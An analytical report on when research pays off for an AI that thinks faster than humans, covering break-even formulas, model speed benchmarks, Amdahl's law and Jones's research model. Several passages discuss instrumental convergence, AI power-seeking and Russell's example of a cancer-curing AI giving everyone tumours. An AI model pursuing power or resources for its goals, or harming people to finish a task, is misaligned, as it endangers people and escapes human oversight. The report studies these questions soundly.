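# Subjective and calendar time: when research pays off for a fast-thinking AI

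## What research payback is, and the two ways to count time

Research is an investment. Someone spends effort, money and materials, waits for a result, and then collects the gains for as long as the result stays useful. The project has paid back once the gains exceed what was spent. Whether it does depends on the size of the gains and the time left to collect them. An agent (a person, firm or machine that acts towards a goal) therefore has less reason to do research if it faces a deadline.

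An AI system that thinks much faster than a person complicates this. If it thinks a hundred times as fast, it does a century of human thinking in one year, so a deadline that would rule out research for a person may leave the AI plenty of time. But it still has to wait for metal to cool, cells to divide and builders to put up a factory. How soon research pays off for such an AI matters for forecasts of what it would do, in particular whether it would still have reason to invent something first if its goal runs out next month or next year.

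A chart by the cartoonist Randall Munroe gives a simple example of the payback calculation. It shows how long a person can work on speeding up a routine task before the work takes more time than it saves. The explain xkcd wiki page *Is It Worth the Time?* works through the entry for a tool that cuts one minute off a weekly task. Over five years the task comes up 260 times, so the tool saves 260 minutes, or about 4.3 hours. Building the tool saves time overall if it takes less than that.

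If the deadline is one year instead of five, the tool saves only 52 minutes, and somebody who spent four hours building it loses more than three hours. The savings take 240 weeks, a little over four and a half years, to match the time spent building it. This is the tool's break-even deadline, the shortest deadline by which a project saves as much time as it took.

Delay is separate from the time spent working. Suppose the tool needs a part that takes a year to arrive. The builder still works only four hours, but the savings and the break-even deadline both come a year later. A quicker builder could do the work in two hours but would still wait a year for the part.

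The chart treats every minute as equally valuable, which is often wrong. Explain xkcd points out that storing emergency numbers in a telephone may take longer than it saves and still be worth doing, because seconds count in a fire. A program that hundreds of people use also justifies far more work than a program for one. Commenters on the page add that some time-saving tools never work and that the rest need upkeep. All of this applies to research, where the effort is usually certain but the gain is only probable.

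### Why better technology would serve most goals

The standard argument for expecting an AI to want new technology comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable agent might want only to count grains of sand or compute digits of pi. But some intermediate aims would help with nearly any final goal. Agents with very different final goals would therefore share many instrumental reasons, which are reasons to want something because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom calls this thesis "instrumental convergence". The shared aims include survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, more resources and better technology.

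Bostrom uses "better technology" to mean, at its simplest, more efficient ways of turning given inputs into outputs that the agent values. Better technology in this sense helps with almost any goal, because the agent gets more of what it values from the same inputs. An agent that has to build things benefits from engineering that is faster, more reliable, and uses less material and energy. A software agent benefits from algorithms that let it run faster on the same hardware, so research can also increase its thinking speed.

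Bostrom qualified the claim from the start by noting that an agent has to weigh a technology's benefits against what it takes to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with technology already in use. The result also depends on the agent's values. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, even though the looms made textile production more efficient. Bostrom thinks the case for technology holds for a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals that can settle global policy alone. However, footnote 16 of the paper lists reasons why even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, have a final value that forbids it, or fear for its own stability. Development might also take more resources than the expected benefit justifies, for instance because the singleton has a very high discount rate that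 "strongly discourages investment".

Discounting means giving less weight to outcomes the later they come. A steep discounter counts the resources used for research at nearly full value, because they are used first, and counts the benefit at a fraction of its value. The longer the delay between the two, the less worthwhile the research looks. In the next footnote, Bostrom observes that an agent with a constant discount rate need not stop sending out space probes at some late date, because the present value of the resources a far-future launch would use shrinks by the same factor as the present value of what the probe would bring in. A deadline, by contrast, can make a project that was worth starting in January pointless by November, because results count in full up to the date and not at all afterwards. Footnote 16 also leaves open which unit of time the discount rate applies to, and the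 choice makes a large difference for an agent that thinks far faster than people.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the claim that most goals favour technology. Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and proves that they are equally likely to favour either of any two acts. Such an agent therefore has no better than even odds of choosing technological innovation. Random desires also slightly favour acts with predictable results, which counts somewhat against research.

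A reader of an earlier draft objected that none of the models contains an action like building a technology now in order to use it later. Gallow replied that the result covers any two long-run plans, whatever they contain, as long as the agent settles on a plan and sticks to it. Plans that open up more choices later are favoured because they are more numerous but disfavoured because they are less predictable, and Gallow did not know which effect would be larger in the reader's richer example. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found "an element of truth" in the related claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubted how much it predicts about an agent whose goals are unknown. The random draw matters less when the goal is known. If a company has built an AI to produce or discover something in particular, one can ask whether a given technology would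 help.

Gallow's paper distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue, and this is the part of the paper more useful for thinking about payback. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but most people sensibly do not try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar line between what would raise the chance of reaching a goal and what agents will pursue, given their other goals. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would be irrational for this agent, because it would delay the delivery.

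That is a payback problem with a very short deadline. Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire technology at much lower cost, and so would pursue it where a human would not. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so nobody can say how large the costs are without knowing its desires. This seems right in general. But once the goal and the deadline are fixed, part of the cost is time, and whether faster thinking reduces it depends on how research works.

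### Calendar time and subjective time

Calendar time is the time a clock measures, and it is the same for every agent. Subjective time is the amount of thinking an agent does, measured by how long a human would need to do the same thinking. An agent's thinking speed, *s*, is its subjective time divided by calendar time. A human has *s* = 1, and an AI with *s* = 100 does a hundred days of human thinking in one day. In a real system, *s* is harder to measure than to define.

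*Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes an illustration by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They imagine an upload, a software copy of a human brain, running a thousand times faster than the original and watching the world through a video camera. The world would appear to it slowed down a thousandfold, so a ten-minute chemical reaction would take almost seven days of subjective time.

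The illustration describes how the world would appear to a mind, which introduces a separate meaning of "subjective time", namely how long a period feels. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes that a minute sometimes feels much longer than a minute. Digital minds might experience far more time than humans do in the same objective period, so that a pain lasting seconds could be more like a human pain lasting hours, and Mogensen asks what that would mean for their welfare. Subjective time in the sense of *s* measures only work done, so even a machine that feels nothing can have a thinking speed of a hundred.

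### Horizons and deadlines

An agent's horizon is how far ahead outcomes still count for its goal. A horizon can fade gradually, as with discounting, or end sharply at a deadline, after which nothing further counts. For example, if someone wants a flood wall finished before the spring thaw, a faster building method that arrives after the thaw is worth nothing for that purpose.

The word has another meaning in AI evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, publishes a "time horizon" for many of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks but still measured them by human completion time, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time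 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This number measures difficulty. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully. METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that the steps have to wait for one another, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Multiplying the human time by the same factor does not necessarily add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

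METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with subjective time because both are measured in human time. But two models could have the same METR time horizon while one finishes its tasks in an hour and the other in a minute. Neither the METR time horizon nor a model's speed measures how far into the future the model's goals reach, which is what "horizon" means in a question about payback.

### The argument from thinking speed

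With these terms in place, the case for thinking that speed makes research worthwhile has four steps:

1. The AI thinks *s* times as fast as a human.
2. A deadline *T* years away therefore leaves room for *sT* years of its thinking.
3. Thinking accounts for most of what research costs and most of the delay before it pays.
4. So research that is too slow to pay for a human with that deadline pays for the AI.

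Suppose a project needs ten years of human thinking and almost nothing else, and the deadline is one year away. A human researcher working alone would miss the deadline by nine years. An AI with *s* = 100 would finish in about five weeks and have forty-seven weeks left to collect the gains. The research would therefore pay off, but it doesn't follow that the AI would do it, for the reasons Gallow and Thorstad give.

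Step 2 follows by arithmetic if the goal's time horizon is measured in calendar time, as when a customer wants something by December. It fails if the horizon is measured in the AI's own thinking time. At *s* = 100, an AI that cares only about what happens within its next subjective year has less than four calendar days. Extra speed gives that AI no additional thinking before its horizon ends, and it leaves less calendar time for anything slow.

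The main dispute is about step 3. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a thought experiment about a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the whole biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because mass trials are the fastest way to find out which compounds work. Russell meant this as a warning about badly specified goals, and Thorstad quotes it for a different purpose, but even in this story the trials take much longer than the thinking.

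In a less extreme case from METR's own work, the thousand or so test runs behind a time-horizon estimate should in theory take about a day. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, because equipment fails, tasks need repair and several people have to check any runs that look suspicious.

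## What it means for an AI to think faster

The argument from thinking speed starts with an AI that thinks *s* times as fast as a human, and illustrations of it usually make *s* very large. Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes one from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a brain emulation, another name for an upload, running ten thousand times as fast as the original brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (Several hours is generous. A cup that falls one metre lands in just under half a second, which is about an hour and a quarter at this speed.)

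*s* is easy to define for an emulation, because an emulation does the same thing as the brain and one can time the two side by side. Language models do not work like brains, so anyone who wants a value of *s* for them has to decide what to time.

### Why clock rates mislead

Comparing hardware speeds can be a misleading way to estimate how much faster an AI thinks. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. The clock in a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. By this measure, the AI would be ten million or more times faster.

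Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why clock speed is a poor measure of an AI's thinking speed. A GPU does nothing useful in a single clock tick. Reading from its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Because of such delays, an Nvidia A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even two small matrices, and about 100 microseconds for a multiplication large enough to use the chip well. A large language model has on the order of 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per pass through the model.

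The model takes 20 milliseconds to produce one token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. It can't start the next token until that one is finished, so it writes about 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times per token.

Erdil also compared how much arithmetic brains and chips can do. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, the newest chip when Erdil wrote. That would be enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the day thought faster than people. This seems too strong, because meeting a deadline depends on how soon the work is done, and no person writes thousands of tokens a second, even if the brain may have the capacity for it.

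### Words per second and time per task

Output speed is easy to measure. Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second is still close to what customers get from leading models at standard speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists 45 to 49 tokens a second for OpenAI's September 2026 model (*GPT-6 Astra*) and 62 for an Anthropic model from the same month (*Claude Fable 5.1*).

Much higher speeds are now available at a premium. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, on chips made by Cerebras. A GPU keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) on separate memory chips, so they must be moved to the processor repeatedly (Cerebras, 2026). Cerebras makes one chip out of an entire silicon wafer and keeps the weights beside the circuits that use them. GPUs have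 become faster too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) gives a speed of up to eight times the standard mode, which would be a little under 400 tokens a second.

In the comments under the post, Erdil estimated that someone typing quickly writes about one word a second, and that 50 tokens a second is perhaps 20 words. Compared with typing, a standard model has an *s* of about 20, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode has an *s* of about 300. An adult who reads 240 words a minute takes in four words a second, so compared with reading, these values fall to 5 and 75. All of these are far below Bostrom's ten thousand and the ten million from clock rates.

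Writing speed doesn't measure thinking speed, in people or in models. A model that needs ten times as many words as a person to reach the same answer loses most of its speed advantage. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 200 seconds to begin its answer, according to Artificial Analysis. At 45 tokens a second, that is roughly 9,000 tokens of reasoning.

The time taken to finish the same task equally well is a better measure than output speed, and it can change a great deal while output speed stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the new model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. The new model also had a higher success rate. The two models have similar standard output speeds, so most of the saving probably came from taking fewer or shorter steps. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026)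 reports that Sol in Ultrafast mode finished 2,500 expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and was about as accurate.

These tests compare models with one another. METR observed that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete successfully. This is closer to a direct measurement of *s*, and it suggests a lower figure than the typing comparison does, at least at standard speeds.

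An AI's speed relative to people, *s*, also depends heavily on the task. Erdil notes that computers multiply 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster than people. But in 1997, a chess program on an ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to match them, so its *s* for top-level chess was far below 1. For tasks that an AI cannot do at all, *s* has no useful value. Payback depends on the value of *s* for research at the quality the project needs.

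### Speed, copies and working hours

Claims that an AI can do a century of work in a year often combine serial speed, which is how fast a single line of thought moves forward, with two other advantages. An AI can run as many copies at once, and it can work without breaks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, separate instances that work on parts of the job. The model could do both even if each instance wrote no faster than a person.

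An AI that works without breaks works about four times as many hours a year as a full-time employee, who works around 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. This changes the earlier example of a project that needs ten years of human thinking. If those are years of thinking around the clock, an AI with *s* = 100 finishes in about five weeks. If they are working years, which total 20,000 hours, it finishes in 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

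How much copies help depends on how the work divides up. Suppose a proof consists of a hundred lemmas, each of which builds on the exact wording of the one before and takes a day of thinking at human speed. An AI with *s* = 100 proves a lemma about every 14 minutes and finishes the theorem in a day. A hundred copies at human speed can all spend the first day on the first lemma, but none of them can start on the second until the first is finished. The proof therefore takes them a hundred days, as long as it would take a single copy at that speed.

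If the lemmas were independent, each copy could take one and the whole set would be ready in a day. Copies can also speed up a single lemma if it takes a day mainly because most approaches fail. They can try different approaches at the same time and may prove it within a few hours. But because the lemmas depend on one another, the copies still need enough time for a hundred successful attempts in sequence. A fast mind has no corresponding weakness, since it can do independent pieces one after another and finish as soon as the copies would.

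Running more copies of an AI is easier than making each copy faster. A GPU can work on many requests during the 20 milliseconds in Erdil's calculation, but each request still gets only one new token. As Cerebras points out, adding more GPUs raises the total output but doesn't automatically make a single response faster. The chips have to synchronise after every layer of the model, and beyond some number of chips, the extra coordination takes more time than the extra hardware saves.

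### What speed costs

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a brain emulation running at a million times human speed would cost at least a million times as much as one running at human speed, because doing the same computation in a millionth of the time takes at least a million times the hardware. A million such emulations would do the work of a trillion people, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could devote that much work to one field of research.

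Running an AI faster costs more per hour of calendar time. If cost rises in proportion to speed, ten years of thinking costs the same whether it takes ten years or five minutes, and a faster AI gets its results earlier for the same money. In practice, speed has cost more than that. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. Running it continuously therefore costs five times as much per hour for 2.5 times as much thinking. The premium was higher on an earlier model, for which The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported up to six times the standard price for the same gain in speed, or up to fifteen times as much per hour.

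A GPU that has loaded a model's weights can apply them to many users' requests at once. Faster answers cost more because the chip must handle fewer requests at a time, which lowers its total output. Newer hardware reduces this trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system produces 20 times the total output of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times when each gets 120.

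Much greater speeds may be possible with far more hardware. In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that a model with 175 billion weights could run about a million times faster than a brain if every weight had its own circuit. This would take as much silicon as roughly 310,000 H100s. Erdil doubted that such designs could reach that speed. A single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> of these circuits, far more than the engineer's model needs, would cover about two square kilometres. Signals cannot cross it faster than light, so its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second, too slowly for a millionfold gain over the brain. The engineer replied that the design would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links. He or she also thought that nobody would build it, because slower, shared hardware earns more from the same silicon and electricity.

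Developers can also get speed by giving up quality. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller version of another model that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. Developers can even vary how long a single model thinks. GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis' main index rises from 43 at its lowest effort setting to 57 at its highest, while the time per task rises from 3.1 minutes to 19.2. The model already scores 55 at 8 minutes, so the last 11 minutes add only two points.

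When GPT-4 was new, forum users argued about whether developers would choose faster or better thinking. One side noted that people preferred GPT-4 to the quicker GPT-3.5. They expected developers to accept delays for better quality in the most important future decisions too, and to settle on AIs that think at speeds within a factor of ten or a hundred of human speed. The other side thought this could not last in an economy that doubled every few weeks, because AIs would have to design and build things so quickly that they would need to think far faster than people.

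Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the first view for now. The highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, takes 41.5 minutes and costs $26.54 per task, while the quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* takes 0.6 minutes. But slowness and quality are only loosely linked. The next model on the leaderboard scores 62 to Fable's 65 and takes only 14.1 minutes. The Ultrafast and fast modes run the same model with the same abilities, so a customer who can afford them no longer has to choose between speed and quality.

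Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, the category most like research, and fast mode for urgent work with tight deadlines. A research project due on Friday would fit both categories, and an AI working on it would presumably pay for fast mode if it could.

### Computers that seem slow

Thinking faster does not speed up the computers that an AI uses. An AI that writes software still has to wait for a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a machine can run, and for test suites, which check that the program works. If compiling takes ten minutes, an AI with *s* = 100 waits nearly 17 hours of subjective time. To an AI thinking at a million times human speed, a 10-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 10 kilohertz. The faster an AI thinks, the more subjective time its software experiments take, although these experiments are often assumed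 to take an AI almost no time.

A mild version of this already occurs. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 14 times as fast as standard mode, but Cerebras found that it finished a sample of professional tasks in law, finance and engineering only 5.6 times as fast. If all text generation sped up 14 times, these figures would fit a one-hour task in which generating text originally took about 53 minutes and everything else, such as running tools, took 7. Ultrafast mode would cut the 53 minutes to less than 4 but leave the 7 unchanged, so nearly two thirds of the remaining time would be spent on something other than thinking.

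Some of the time an AI spends waiting for software can also be shortened. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with an update to the software its models use to operate a computer, and the two changes together made tasks on one web-browsing benchmark finish 1.9 times as fast. An AI can also split a test suite across many machines, although the longest single test still takes as long as before. Compilers speed up along with the AI if processors of every kind improve, but they fall further behind if the AI's speed comes from chips built to run language models, because compilers still run on ordinary processors.

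## How thinking speed changes the date research pays off

Waiting for a compiler takes an AI a few minutes. A research project can involve much longer waits, for experiments to run and for somebody to build what the research has produced, and faster thinking shortens neither. A simple model, made up for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how such waits affect the date research pays off.

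### The break-even formula

A project needs *W* years of serial thinking, counted at human speed. It also needs *n* experiments, run one after another, each with a latency (the calendar time from start to result) of *L* years. Building and deploying the invention then takes *F* years. The project has a fixed cost *K*, and the invention yields *g* per calendar year once it is in use.

An agent with thinking speed *s* does the thinking in *W*/*s* years, so the invention comes into use after *W*/*s* + *nL* + *F* years. The gains need another *K*/*g* years to match the outlay. The break-even deadline is therefore:

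*W*/*s* + *nL* + *F* + *K*/*g*

Thinking speed appears only in the first term.

Suppose a company wants a furnace lining that saves fuel. Finding one takes four years of thinking and six experiments of a month each, and making and installing it takes another six months. The project costs $10 million and the lining saves $10 million of fuel a year, so the savings take one year to match the outlay. For a human researcher, the break-even deadline is 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 6 years. An AI with *s* = 100 does the thinking in about two weeks, so its break-even deadline is 2.04 years. Faster thinking can't bring the deadline below 2 years, because everything other than the thinking still takes that long.

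| Thinking speed (*s*) | Break-even deadline in calendar years | The same deadline in subjective years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 204 |
| 10,000 | 2.0004 | 20,004 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first, modest increases in speed. Going from human speed to twice human speed saves two years, while going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed saves two weeks. At *s* = 5, which fits METR's comparison of AI agents with people, the furnace project breaks even after 2.8 years, saving 3.2 of the 4 years that faster thinking could save.

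Whether the project is profitable therefore depends on thinking speed only if the deadline is between two and six years away. With seven years, a human could do it profitably. To make a profit with three years, an agent needs an *s* of at least 4, rising to 8 with two and a half years and 40 with 2.1 years. With eighteen months, the project loses money however fast the agent thinks.

The last column of the table shows what happens to the argument from thinking speed. An AI with *s* = 100 and a three-year deadline does have 300 subjective years, as the argument claims. But it needs 204 of them to break even on a project that takes a human six. Only 4 of the 204 go on thinking. The experiments take 50, making and installing the lining takes another 50, and the fuel savings take 100 to add up to the outlay. The AI's horizon is a hundred times as long as a human's in subjective time, but its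 break-even deadline is 34 times as long, so longer waits use up most of the difference. (The AI need not sit idle for 200 subjective years. It can work on something else, if it has something else worth doing, or stop running and save the cost.)

Companies such as Hewlett-Packard have made similar calculations. Hewlett-Packard used a chart called the Return Map, which plots a product's cumulative investment, sales and profit against time. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *The Hewlett-Packard Return Map*, its measures include "Time-to-Market", "Break-Even-After-Release" and "Break-Even-Time". Time-to-Market corresponds roughly to the first three terms of the formula, Break-Even-After-Release to the last term, and Break-Even-Time to the total. PCB007 Magazine's *Break-even Time (BET)* (2024) defines break-even time as the time from the start of a project until cumulative net profits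 equal the cumulative investment. This definition discounts the profits, which the simple formula does not.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that thinking stops while experiments run. A human who could do six months of the thinking during the experiments would break even after five and a half years instead of six. The AI could save at most the two weeks it spends thinking, so overlapping the work narrows the gap between their break-even dates.

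The formula also assumes the same outlay at every speed, but faster thinking usually costs more. At Anthropic's fast-mode rates, thinking 2.5 times as fast doubles the cost of thinking. If half of the $10 million pays for thinking, the outlay rises to $15 million, and the fuel savings take eighteen months to match it. An agent that starts at human speed should still pay for the extra speed, because its break-even deadline falls from 6 years to 4.1. If an AI already has *s* = 100, it should keep its current speed, because going faster would save nine days of thinking but add six months to the time it takes to recover its money.

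Finally, research can fail. If half of all such projects produce nothing, the expected gain per year halves, and recovering the outlay takes an average of two years instead of one. This adds a year to the break-even deadline at every thinking speed.

### When the argument from speed holds exactly

For some projects the argument is exactly right. A mathematician who wants to prove as many theorems as possible before a deadline, and normally proves ten a year, could spend four years developing a new method. The mathematician would prove forty fewer theorems in that time. The method would then yield forty extra theorems a year, making up the loss in one more year, so the break-even deadline is five years.

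An AI with *s* = 100 that works in the same way develops the method in about fifteen days. It also gives up forty theorems, but afterwards the method yields forty extra theorems per subjective year, which is 4,000 per calendar year. The AI makes up its loss in less than four more days, eighteen days after it started.

Here every term of the formula is divided by *s*. With a deadline *T*, the AI collects gains at the rate *sg* for *T* − *W*/*s* years, so its net gain is *sg*(*T* − *W*/*s*) − *K*. This equals *g*(*sT* − *W*) − *K*, which is what a human would gain with a deadline of *sT*. The AI with 18 days therefore has the same net gain as the human with five years, and any project of this kind that is worthwhile for one is worthwhile for the other.

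This holds only if the research involves no waiting and the gains also come from thinking. If a customer will take only a fixed number of proofs a year, the gains accumulate at a calendar rate. The AI still develops the method in fifteen days, but then needs a whole year to recover the time it spent, so its break-even deadline is 1.04 years. The tool from the xkcd example has the same limitation, because a weekly task still comes up only once a week for a fast AI.

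An argument about runaway progress applies this rescaling repeatedly. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after "every two subjective years of work". Once AIs as capable as humans do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would become infinite within that time. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, but thinks speed might still approach the physical limits.

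Yudkowsky later set out the assumptions in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 essay that imagines chip engineers as uploads running on the chips they design. If *y* is the subjective time they have spent on research and their speed grows exponentially with it, then d*y*/d*t* = *e*<sup>*y*</sup>. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at the calendar date *C*. He stipulated that the engineers have fast sensors and robotic hands. If those limited the engineers' progress, their rate of improvement would have to be used in the equation instead. He described the scenario as an illustration rather than a forecast.

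The essay also points out that the history of computing cannot settle whether progress depends on the number of years that pass or on the amount of work researchers do in them, because for human researchers the two have always increased together. The amount of work grows faster than the number of years only when the researchers speed up.

Even a short manufacturing delay is enough to stop the explosion. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work plus six calendar months to manufacture the new chips. The first doubling then takes two and a half years, the second eighteen months, the third a year, and later ones get closer and closer to six months. Ten doublings take about nine years, instead of about four without the delay. Speed still grows exponentially, but it never becomes infinite.

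### Amdahl's law

The floor under the furnace project's break-even deadline is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument about computers. Amdahl (1967) was responding to some engineers' expectation that large gains in computing could come only from linking many processors. He argued that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", such as moving data around. This work appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would limit parallel machines to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

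Amdahl's paper contained no equation. The usual modern version says that if a fraction *p* of a job's original time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

A human needs five years to put the furnace lining into use, and four of those years, or 80%, are thinking. An AI with *s* = 100 would do it 4.8 times sooner, and an infinitely fast AI would do it 5 times sooner. The break-even deadline improves even less, by at most a factor of 3, because the year spent recovering the outlay does not shrink either. Even if thinking took up 99% of the time to a result, an AI with *s* = 100 would get the result only about 50 times sooner, because the remaining 1% would take about as long as all of its thinking.

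Amdahl thought that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. Research is similar. Once the AI in the furnace example thinks at *s* = 100, doubling its speed saves about a week, while shortening the experiments and construction by a tenth saves more than five weeks.

Chip design is a recent example of one step in a process speeding up far more than the others. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, lists circuit layout and routing as taking hours with AI instead of months. The remaining bottlenecks include reliability testing and the share of a factory's chips that work.

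Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a more powerful computer rarely run the same problem on it. They run a bigger one, such as a simulation with a finer grid, sized to finish in the time they have. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson's group ran three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula would predict speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The group measured 1,016 to 1,021 because it had scaled up the problems to suit the machine, and the serial part had hardly grown.

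Gustafson's point applies to a fast-thinking AI too. A human takes five years to put the furnace lining into use, with four years of thinking and one of waiting. In the same five years, also with one year of waiting, an AI with *s* = 100 can do 400 years of thinking. A human would need 401 years to do the same, so the AI completes this larger project about 80 times as fast as a human would, although it would complete the original project only 4.8 times as fast.

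Thinking about the same six experiments for 400 years might not be worth much more than thinking about them for four, so the AI would probably do better to choose different projects. For example, a project might need forty years of thinking and a month of waiting, and its gains might match its outlay six months after it ends. No human with a deadline less than forty years away would start it. An AI with *s* = 100 would break even in just under a year, sooner than on the furnace lining, which needs only a tenth as much thought. Speed thus makes the biggest difference to projects that need a lot of thought and little else. But it doesn't help an agent whose goal requires the furnace lining itself within eighteen months.

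### Jones's model of research with AI

The furnace example has one researcher and one product. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks a broader question: how much would better AI raise the rate of progress that a laboratory or a whole field gets for its money? In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. "Machines" covers microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress is proportional to an average of what the tasks produce:

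[∫ *r*(*j*)<sup>*θ*</sup> d*j*]<sup>1/*θ*</sup>

Here *r*(*j*) is the output of task *j*, and the integral sums over all the tasks. The bottleneck parameter *θ* (theta) sets how far good performance at one task can make up for poor performance at another. If *θ* = 1, the formula is an ordinary average and there are no bottlenecks. If *θ* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. As *θ* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the output of the worst task.

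Jones illustrates the difference with two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. If one of them improves without limit, their ordinary average also grows without limit, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2. Amdahl's law is the case *θ* = −1, because the time a job takes is the sum of the times its parts take, which makes its overall speed a harmonic mean of the parts' speeds. Earlier work by Jones and a co-author estimated *θ* for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found it was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. That work looked at differences between the people on a team, so its estimates may not apply to machines. Separate estimates for AI research itself are more contested.

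Jones also gives a more everyday reason to expect strong bottlenecks. A computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

About two thirds of research spending goes on labour, so Jones takes the machine share, *x*, to be one third. If machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of (1 − *x*)<sup>(1−*θ*)/*θ*</sup>. With *θ* = −1 this is 1/(2/3)<sup>2</sup>, or 2.25. But AI cannot replace a telescope or a laboratory building. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at those, the factor is 1.44.

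Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines and *θ* = −1, progress could speed up by these factors:

| Share of current human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

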